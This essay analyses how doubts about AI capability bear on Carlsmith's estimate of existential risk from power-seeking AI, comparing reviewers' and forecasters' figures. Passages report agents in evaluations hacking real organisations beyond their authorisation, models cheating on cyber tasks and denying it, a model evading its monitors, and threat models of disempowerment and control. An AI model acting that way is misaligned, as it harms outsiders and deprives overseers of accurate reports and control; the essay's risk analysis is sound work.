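Any ceiling has to be at least as high as what AI can already do. The OECD's stall scenario was soon too low on the measure for which it had the best data. GPT-5 could complete software tasks of 26 minutes with 80% success, and doubling that gives a plateau of 52 minutes. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a model had reached 3.1 hours, more than three times as long. A model's horizon, the length of task it can complete, is always longer at 50% success than at 80%. GPT-5's was eight times as long, and the newer model's would have to be only 1.3 times as long to pass the scenario's four hours at 50% success.

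The rise from 26 minutes to 3.1 hours also happened within ten months of GPT-5's release. At the seven-month doubling rate in the OECD's third scenario, it would have taken about twenty months. The comparison is rough because estimates of long horizons depend heavily on the tasks in the test, but the gap is too large to be consistent with a stall. The faster growth of Anthropic's capability index is also evidence against a stall. If Dwarkesh Patel is right about the Millennium Prize problem, AI has also gone well beyond the university-level mathematics in the stall scenario.

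These results leave open both a ceiling at expert level and one that allows AI to surpass experts in only a few fields. Developers can train AI most effectively on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and code, so AI would do well on these tests even if it could never do much else. A system that can't learn from experience or handle physical objects could still have a long software horizon. In the data that Hobbs and colleagues used, the time a car could drive itself without human help was doubling only every 20 months. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not mean that a system can build working software.

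When AI passes a proposed ceiling, the person has to move all their credence in that ceiling to the remaining possibilities. In the earlier example, 20% was on a ceiling below the APS level. Suppose all of it was on the level in the OECD's stall scenario, and AI passes that level. If the new results were equally likely under the other two possibilities, their credences rise in proportion, from 30% to 37.5% for the ceiling with superhuman skill in a few fields and from 50% to 62.5% for no relevant ceiling. The total risk rises from 3.1% to 3.9%.

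Someone who now moves the lowest ceiling up to the level of 2026 is making a new claim, which needs its own evidence and shouldn't be given the old 20% by default.

### Limits on power instead of capability

Someone can expect AI to become extremely capable and still think people will be able to keep it under control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and they distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how much it can change in the world). dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that they deny that more capable systems automatically become more powerful. Power also depends on the access and authority people give a system, and people can withhold both.

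People also gain power from their tools, including AI, so an AI system should be compared with people who have those tools, not with an unaided person. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to control AI with methods already common in engineering, such as audits, fail-safes and the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

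They also have doubts about capability itself. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so a computer can far surpass them. In writing, the limit lies in the task itself. In medical research, the limit is missing knowledge, which more intelligence alone does not supply. Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess. If so, AI's ceiling will be not far above human level on most tasks.

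This argument would remove Carlsmith's first step only if no task that confers significant power were like chess. Hacking seems to be a counterexample. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that automated tools have for years found software vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. They mention these tools because defenders had them too and used them to make systems safer. That is a reason to doubt disempowerment, but not to doubt that AI can outperform people at something dangerous.

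Narayanan's speed limit would delay useful AI without capping it, so it affects the estimate differently from a lower ceiling. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real work. Ajeya Cotra asks him whether AI might instead transfer what it learns from fields where data is easy to collect, which would weaken the speed limit.

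The argument about power mainly lowers the probabilities of high-impact failures and disempowerment (steps 4 and 5). It might also slightly lower the probability of strong incentives (step 2), if companies find they can profit from AI without giving it much freedom. Suppose it halves the probability of high-impact failures, from 65% to 32.5%, and cuts disempowerment from 40% to 10%. Carlsmith's total then falls from 5.1% to 0.6%, with the capability forecast still at 65%. To get the same total from a capability discount alone, a sceptic would have to cut the capability forecast from 65% to 8%.

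Whether the later figures should fall so far depends on how well the limits hold. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned system that gets around its limits. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that rivals can match the most advanced capabilities within months, so the limits would have to work for many developers and users. They therefore put more weight on resilience, which means strengthening likely targets and preparing to recover from attacks. Their recommendations include better screening of orders for synthetic biology and AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids. These measures could also help against misaligned AI, but they justify lower figures for the later steps only if they are put in place, and Kapoor and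 Narayanan call government efforts on resilience so far underwhelming.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this argument's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". It also denies that control without alignment can make AI safe enough. This last objection matters most for steps 4 and 5, because least privilege and audits are meant to work even when a system has bad objectives. They have to keep working as systems improve, so a capability ceiling would make Narayanan and Kapoor's position easier to defend.

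Another objection is that people may choose to give AI more power. The profit motive and the race between the United States and China both encourage them to remove whatever slows adoption. Carlsmith counted the growing pressure to remove slow human supervisors among the incentives, and that pressure also works against the controls the argument relies on. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but worries that it develops abilities its developers did not expect. A developer who does not know what a system can do will struggle to decide what access is safe to give it.

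*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, though limited. Several years of slow adoption are evidence about how organisations respond to current systems, but much weaker evidence about whether they could contain far more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view in *AI as Normal Technology* as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The mixture formula works for a limit on power as well as for a ceiling on capability. If a reader puts 60% on the limits holding, with a risk of 0.6%, and 40% on Carlsmith's original figures, the total risk is 2.4%. Most of that comes from the 40% case, so a reader who finds their median outcome convincing still has to decide how likely the limits are to fail.

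## Risks that do not depend on the discounted milestone

A ceiling on AI capability below the APS level reduces Carlsmith's 5.1% to zero, because his estimate covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking APS systems. People can still use less capable AI to attack a power grid or help make a biological weapon, and an organisation can give a vital job to a system that can't do it reliably. An estimate of all the risk from AI has to include these possibilities.

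### Adding the omitted catastrophes

Every catastrophe from AI either comes through Carlsmith's six steps or comes about in some other way. With p for the timelines step, c for the conditional risk and u for the probability of a catastrophe by another route, the total is

p × c + u.

A forecaster should count each catastrophe only once, according to what initially caused it. If criminals tell an APS system to attack hospitals and it obeys, the attack counts toward u, because the system did not seek power against its designers' wishes.

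The risk from other routes, u, may still depend on the milestone. Suppose these routes carry a 3% risk if APS systems become feasible and a 1% risk if they don't. If the probability p that APS systems become feasible is 65%, u is 2.3%. Cutting p to 45% lowers u to 1.9%. That is a 17% fall, compared with a 31% fall in the risk through Carlsmith's chain. No discount on APS systems can lower u below 1%, which corresponds to r in the mixture formula for ceilings.

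Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the danger into misaligned systems, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive pressure. They warn that these overlap, since competition can weaken safeguards and someone misusing AI can use an autonomous system. The four components below are similar but split harmful use into cyber and biological misuse. Competitive pressure is not a separate component because it makes all four worse.

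The size of the harm also has to match. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI does not need to be superintelligent to cause serious damage, because narrow skills, wide deployment and access to important systems can be enough. They add that this does not show that moderately capable systems could end humanity's future, which would require a disaster to spread despite every attempt to contain it and leave no way to recover. Below, "catastrophic" means civilisation-scale harm from which people might still recover, and "lesser" means anything smaller.

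Several of these dangers already exist, so they act as a state hazard, which builds up for as long as the systems are in use. If the chance of a catastrophe is h each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If the chance of a catastrophe that does not require APS-level AI were 0.2% a year, an illustrative figure, it would add up to 2.0% over ten years, 3.9% over twenty, and 8.4% over the 44 years from 2026 to Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. If one in ten such catastrophes proved permanent, they would add about 0.8% to Carlsmith's 5.1% existential risk, for a total of roughly 5.9%. If AI capabilities then never reached the APS level, existential risk would fall by 86%, but the chance of one of these catastrophes would still be 8.4%.

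Delaying APS systems adds to this exposure only if their arrival would have ended the danger, for instance because well-behaved systems would guard networks and spot new diseases. Moving their arrival from ten years away to twenty would then raise the chance of a catastrophe before they arrive from 2.0% to 3.9%. Otherwise, people face the same twenty years of exposure whether or not the systems are delayed. A delay reduces exposure only to dangers that have not yet begun. If a dangerous capability arrives five years late, people are exposed to it for fifteen years instead of twenty, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 3.9% to 3.0%.

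### Cyber misuse

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish. AI systems lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors. Tests later that year showed rapid improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

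By December, AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy. Its network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

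The test still differed from a real attack in important ways, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as cautioning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and expected better tools or larger budgets to improve the results.

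OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) classes it as the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the tests, also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

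Attacks on governments that autumn were disruptive but far from catastrophic. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October, shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Canada took its export-permit system offline for a few days, and an attack forced some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline. The Commission's attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source framework that runs attacks largely by itself. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea using it, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

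Delaying APS systems does not take these tools away. Even if AI stopped improving in late 2026, more people would probably gain access to the best models' capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in mid-2026, leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of closed, company-controlled models released four to seven months earlier. Developers cannot recall an open model, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI does not predict that open models will keep up with the latest advances, but if they do, GPT-6 Astra's skills will be freely available during 2027. If capabilities stayed at today's level, defenders could also catch up, because the attacks they prepare for would no longer improve. The yearly risk might therefore rise for a while and then fall.

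Much of the danger would remain even if AI capability stopped at human-expert level. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Under such a ceiling, the danger comes from how many attacks someone can afford to run at once. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a criminal who can try thousands of targets cheaply needs only a few successes to make a profit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If a real attack cost the same and worked once in a hundred attempts, each success would cost $16,800, which a ransom could easily exceed. A sceptic who thinks AI is far less reliable outside tests can therefore still expect a great deal of cybercrime.

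None of these tests measures the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophic attack would have to disable essential services across many organisations at once and keep them from recovering, but the governments attacked in 2026 restored most of their essential services within weeks.

### Biological misuse

How much AI adds to the risk from biological weapons depends mainly on uplift, the extent to which it helps people do things they could not otherwise do. Hong and colleagues tested for uplift in a randomised trial, giving novices harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Among participants with mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

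The trial result is strong evidence against inferring danger from test scores alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one 2025 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, which might suggest that such models could turn novices into competent virologists. The trial gives a good reason to lower that estimate, because it measured how well people did the physical work. But it had only 153 participants, and the success rates represent about four people with AI and five without it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. The result also does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026, or to people with laboratory training.

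AISI found a large effect at an earlier stage, when people plan the work. In its tests, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This result is compatible with the trial's if AI helps people write plans that they lack the skill to carry out. The same article reports that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, which is harder to reconcile with the trial.

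Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is the company's own assessment, and because it concerns skilled groups, it is compatible with a trial that found no benefit for novices. In 2025, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons.

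If Anthropic is right, a ceiling on AI capability at today's level would remove most of the danger from novel weapons but leave whatever danger exists from known ones. A delay in AI progress would postpone AI help with novel weapons and give governments time to screen orders for synthetic DNA and improve vaccines. If capability stopped at human-expert level, AI could not produce designs that no expert could, but many more people could still consult something like an expert.

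Even if chatbots reached a ceiling, specialised biological design tools might continue to improve. One such tool has already generated a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing tools in one study had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Lower reliability should reduce biological risk more than cyber risk. A hacker can discard a failed attempt and start another within minutes, but a novice may spend weeks following bad laboratory advice without noticing the mistake. However, a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, so a single success could be catastrophic. A forecaster can therefore accept that AI gives most novices little help and still consider biological risk the most dangerous of the four components.

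### Accidents from unreliable systems

Someone who thinks that AI is less reliable than companies claim might expect this to make it less dangerous. For accidents, the opposite is true if users still believe the companies. Let N be the number of tasks that people give to AI, f the share that it gets wrong, and d the share of those errors that somebody catches. The number of uncaught errors is

N × f × (1 − d).

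Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company claims its system fails at 1% of tasks when it actually fails at 5%. Customers who believe the claim hand over 10,000 tasks and check them so lightly that they catch only 10% of the errors. They expect 90 uncaught errors and get 450. If they had known the true rate, they might have handed over only 2,000 tasks and caught 80% of the errors, leaving 20. A sceptic who raises her estimate of the failure rate from 1% to 5% should therefore expect five times as many accidents, unless the system's users share her doubts and become more cautious.

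Bengio and colleagues describe documented failures of this kind, including invented legal citations, medical misdiagnoses and financial losses. In one study, AI gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They note that users tend to trust answers that sound confident. Asking the system whether it did the job properly may not reveal a failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks and that most denied it when asked. This evidence shows that over-reliance is possible, but it does not measure the gap between AI's perceived and actual reliability, so the size of the effect remains a matter of judgement.

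Most accidents of this kind harm one patient or one company. A catastrophe would probably require the same failure in many places at once, which is more likely when organisations share a model. If 100 hospitals each have an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, an average of one system fails each day and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If the hospitals all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a day, but each day there is a 1% chance that all 100 systems fail. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence of linked failures in deployed systems, so forecasters have little data for estimating how often failures would spread this far.

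The effect of a capability discount on accidents depends on how users respond. If progress slows and organisations keep handing work to AI, they spend more years relying on systems that make today's errors. If capability never rose above today's level, they might eventually learn where AI fails and check its work better, which would raise d. Systems limited to human-expert level would probably make fewer errors per task, but organisations would give them more work and supervise it less. Slower adoption reduces accidents more reliably because it directly lowers N.

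### Limited loss of control

In 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations in ways that the people running them had not authorised. During a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of AISI's tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure what an attacker might achieve. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

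These incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions and harm outsiders without anyone intending it. They were also warning shots, because people noticed and responded. They provide no direct evidence that an agent could keep control of anything important after people decided to stop it. If the agents already counted as APS systems, the incidents would be early evidence about steps 4 and 5 of his chain, so a forecaster should not count the same danger again in u.

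It is unclear whether newer models make incidents more likely. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if companies give agents four times as much work, halving the rate still doubles the number of incidents. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade its monitors during sabotage tasks. Those findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show an ability more than a tendency, but they still make the drop in flags less reassuring.

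If AI capabilities advance later than forecast or stop at today's level, the agents that have already caused incidents of this kind would still exist. If capabilities stop at human-expert level, large groups of agents could still count as APS systems, and most of the catastrophic risk from them would then be counted in Carlsmith's chain.

### The effect of each discount

Under the table's assumptions, a delay postpones APS systems while today's systems stay in use. "Evidence" marks entries based on tests or events involving existing systems, since neither a delay nor a ceiling removes those systems. "Judgement" marks entries that also depend on how attackers, defenders, users or future systems will behave.

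| Component | Scale of harm | Delay | Ceiling at today's level | Ceiling at human-expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Lesser | Attacks continue (evidence) | Attacks continue (evidence) | Attacks become cheaper and more common (judgement) |
| Cyber misuse | Catastrophic | Exposure lasts longer if APS systems would have ended it (judgement) | Risk falls once defenders catch up (judgement) | Risk remains because attackers can run many copies (judgement) |
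| Biological misuse | Lesser | Help with planning remains (evidence) | Help with planning remains (evidence) | More people get expert-level advice (judgement) |
| Biological misuse | Catastrophic | Help with novel weapons comes later (judgement) | Known weapons become the main danger (judgement) | Risk remains, but without designs beyond any expert (judgement) |
| Accidents | Lesser | Accidents continue (evidence) | Accidents continue, and increase if users stay overconfident (judgement) | Fewer errors per task, but more tasks (judgement) |
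| Accidents | Catastrophic | More years of relying on systems with today's faults (judgement) | Risk is low unless essential services share a model (judgement) | Shared failures remain possible (judgement) |
| Limited loss of control | Lesser | Incidents remain possible (evidence) | Incidents remain possible (evidence) | Incidents may be harder to detect (judgement) |
| Limited loss of control | Catastrophic | Little change for systems below the APS level (judgement) | Very low unless today's agents are already APS systems (judgement) | Most of the risk belongs in Carlsmith's chain (judgement) |

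## Checking whether low risk estimates come from doubts about capability

A forecaster whose estimate of AI risk is a tenth of Carlsmith's may doubt that APS systems will ever exist, or may expect them to exist and do little harm. We can't tell which from the total alone. But dozens of reviewers and forecasters have given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps, so we can see where they disagree with him.

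### Dividing the gap between two estimates

Let R be one person's total and R′ another's, each the product of the same steps. The ratio R′ ÷ R is then the product of the ratios for the separate steps, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Each step's share of the gap is

share = ln(p′ ÷ p) ÷ ln(R′ ÷ R),

where p and p′ are the two people's probabilities for that step. The shares add up to 100%.

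Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, gave the timelines premise a probability of 25%, where Carlsmith gave it 65%. Aschenbrenner's six probabilities multiply to 0.52%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.14%. On a log scale, timelines account for 42% of the difference between the two results (ln(0.25 ÷ 0.65) ÷ ln(0.52 ÷ 5.14) = −0.96 ÷ −2.29 = 0.42).

Percentage points are more familiar, but the result depends on the order in which we change the steps. If we first put Aschenbrenner's 25% for timelines into Carlsmith's chain, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.0%, which is 68% of the difference between their totals. If we change timelines last, the total falls only from 1.4% to 0.5%, or 18% of the difference. The logarithmic share is 42% in any order.

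A step gets a negative share if the person with the lower total gave it the higher probability, and the remaining shares then add up to more than 100%. When two totals are close, the shares can become large without meaning much. For example, the philosopher Christian Tarsney's total was 3.5%, not far below Carlsmith's, and his figure for high-impact failures has a share of 128%.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers doubted

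Open Philanthropy published twelve people's reviews of the report. This table gives eleven reviewers' figures, from the lowest total to the highest, and omits Soares, who used the shorter version of the argument. The totals are those the reviewers stated, which do not always equal the product of their figures for each step.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
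|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no figure | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
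| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

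Seven reviewers gave a lower total risk estimate than Carlsmith. Four of them were also more doubtful about timelines, but the other three, including the two with the lowest totals, thought APS systems were more likely than he did.

The next table divides the gap for four of the seven. Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, so his column compares only the first five steps.

| Step | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Wallace | Thorstad |
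|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 42% | 30% | 163% | −1% |
| Incentives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0% | 39% | 25% | 48% |
| High-impact failures | 0% | 10% | −33% | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 11% | −55% | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 28% | 9% | no figure | 0% |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, both expected APS systems later than Carlsmith did, but most of the gap between their risk estimates and his comes from other steps. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select AI systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because the systems in charge might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. If they had used Carlsmith's 65% for timelines, their totals would have risen only to 1.4% and 0.9%.

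Doubt about capability more than accounts for the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the lower one from Wallace, a philosopher of physics. Wallace's 10% for timelines would by itself reduce Carlsmith's total to 0.8%. But Wallace was more pessimistic about what happens once misaligned systems are in use, which brings his total back up to about 2%. If he agreed with Carlsmith about timelines and changed nothing else, his estimate would be around 11%, twice Carlsmith's.

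Thorstad, also a philosopher, gave APS systems a 75% chance, but his total risk estimate is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. His total is low mainly because he wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and because he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Even the most optimistic capability forecast could raise his total by only a third, because his 75% can only rise to 100%.

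The formula gives great weight to very small probabilities, and people's estimates of them are unstable. In 80,000 Hours' *#200*, a podcast interview, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute described a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers gave the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. This change in how they asked the question lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, which is larger than the gap between Carlsmith's and Thorstad's estimates. Several respondents had picked the smallest number on the list, perhaps to say that the risk is very low. Thorstad's figures deserve more trust than these because he gave reasons for them in a written review. Still, if his 0.1% for alignment difficulty had been 1%, that step's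 share would be 37% instead of 48%, while the share for timelines would hardly change.

The reviewers who were more worried than Carlsmith didn't get there through capability either. Lifland and Nanda gave exactly his 65% for timelines, so it explains none of the difference, although Lifland's total is six times as high. Timelines account for 18% of Levinstein's gap, about 10% of Soares's and 8% of Kokotajlo's. (Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, well short of the 65% he stated. The calculation uses the product.)

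The shares also depend on the estimate chosen for comparison. Carlsmith has since raised his total above 10%, mostly by raising his probabilities for the later steps. If the comparison uses a total of 10% and keeps 65% for timelines, doubt about timelines explains 32% of Aschenbrenner's gap and 24% of Garfinkel's.

A more serious limitation is that the formula measures only the direct effect of a doubt about capability. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved itself at runaway speed or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. His doubt about runaway improvement concerns capability, but the formula counts it under disempowerment. If that doubt fully explained his lower figure for disempowerment, capability would account for 72% of his gap instead of 42%. Wallace suspected that people would have to understand the goals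 of AI systems to build APS systems at all. That belief could explain both his 10% for timelines and his 30% for alignment difficulty.

To separate these effects, someone would have to ask a reviewer to estimate the later steps again, assuming that APS systems exist and keep improving rapidly. A reviewer whose estimates then rose sharply would be a capability sceptic, even if their first answers suggested otherwise.

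### The superforecasters' medians

In September 2022, Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to work through Carlsmith's steps on their own. They then questioned one another's answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. The last column of the table shows how much each step contributes to the gap between Carlsmith's estimates and the 2023 medians.

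| Step | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 27% |
| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | |
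| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The superforecasters' lower total comes entirely from the last three steps. They thought the first three were more likely than Carlsmith did, and using their figures for those steps in his calculation would double his total to about 10%. Between the two rounds, they grew more confident that APS systems would arrive and less inclined to think these systems would take over.

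Multiplying the steps one at a time shows that the superforecasters and Carlsmith diverge mainly in the later steps. The superforecasters' 2023 medians imply roughly a 10% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's figures imply 14%. For the disempowerment of humanity, the superforecasters' figure is 0.5% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last step, which follows disempowerment, because it is largely a question of ethics. Without that step, disempowerment accounts for 89% of the gap.

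However, the product of the median estimates for each step can be higher or lower than the median of the forecasters' totals. For example, one forecaster might give 90% and 10% for two steps, another 50% and 50%, and a third 10% and 90%. The median is 50% for each step, so the product of the medians is 25%. But multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives totals of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. For the superforecasters, the product of the medians was three times the median total in 2022 and a fifth of it in 2023. The shares in the table therefore describe a set of medians and might not match any one person's reasoning.

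The individual answers from 2022 are more mixed than the medians suggest. Eleven of the 21 forecasters gave timelines a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and at least six of those eleven still had totals below 1%. Of the ten who gave timelines a lower probability, nine had totals below 1%. One of the ten put timelines at 5% and had a total of about 0.1%, and doubt about capability explains 68% of the gap between that total and Carlsmith's. So some of the group were sceptical about capability, but many others reached equally low totals without that doubt.

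Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters because their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far their record on short-range questions carried over to a question about 2070. His doubts are a reason for caution about whether 1% is the right total, but they don't affect the finding that the superforecasters' low total did not come from a low forecast of AI capability.

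### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

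The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

The groups also gave similar chances of powerful AI arriving by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The project defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If all of the risk depends on powerful AI, and we treat each group's medians as one person's answers, the risk if powerful AI arrives is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Making the sceptics certain that it would arrive would therefore raise their overall risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

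The institute later scored 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. A sceptic who already gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 can't raise that forecast much to correct for this mistake. She could still conclude that AI will surpass that level of capability sooner than she thought.

The doubt about capability may concern a later milestone. The median sceptic predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant predicted 2045. The groups also gave different timelines for AI far beyond human ability in every relevant field, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists among the main sources of their disagreement. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm.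 Others expected that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

The formula can show how much this might matter. Suppose each group thinks displacement is equally likely in every year until it happens. A median date of 2450 then means about a 12% chance by 2100, and a median date of 2045 means about 91%. If a catastrophe requires displacement, the disagreement about its date explains

ln(0.12 ÷ 0.91) ÷ ln(0.0012 ÷ 0.20) = 40%

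of the gap in risk. The result is sensitive to the assumption, since a median date does not fix the chance by 2100. If the sceptics gave displacement only a 2% chance by then, the share would be about 75%. And displacement isn't a pure measure of capability. People could keep very capable systems from running the world by withholding authority from them, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so some of the 405 years between the two dates may reflect confidence in human control.

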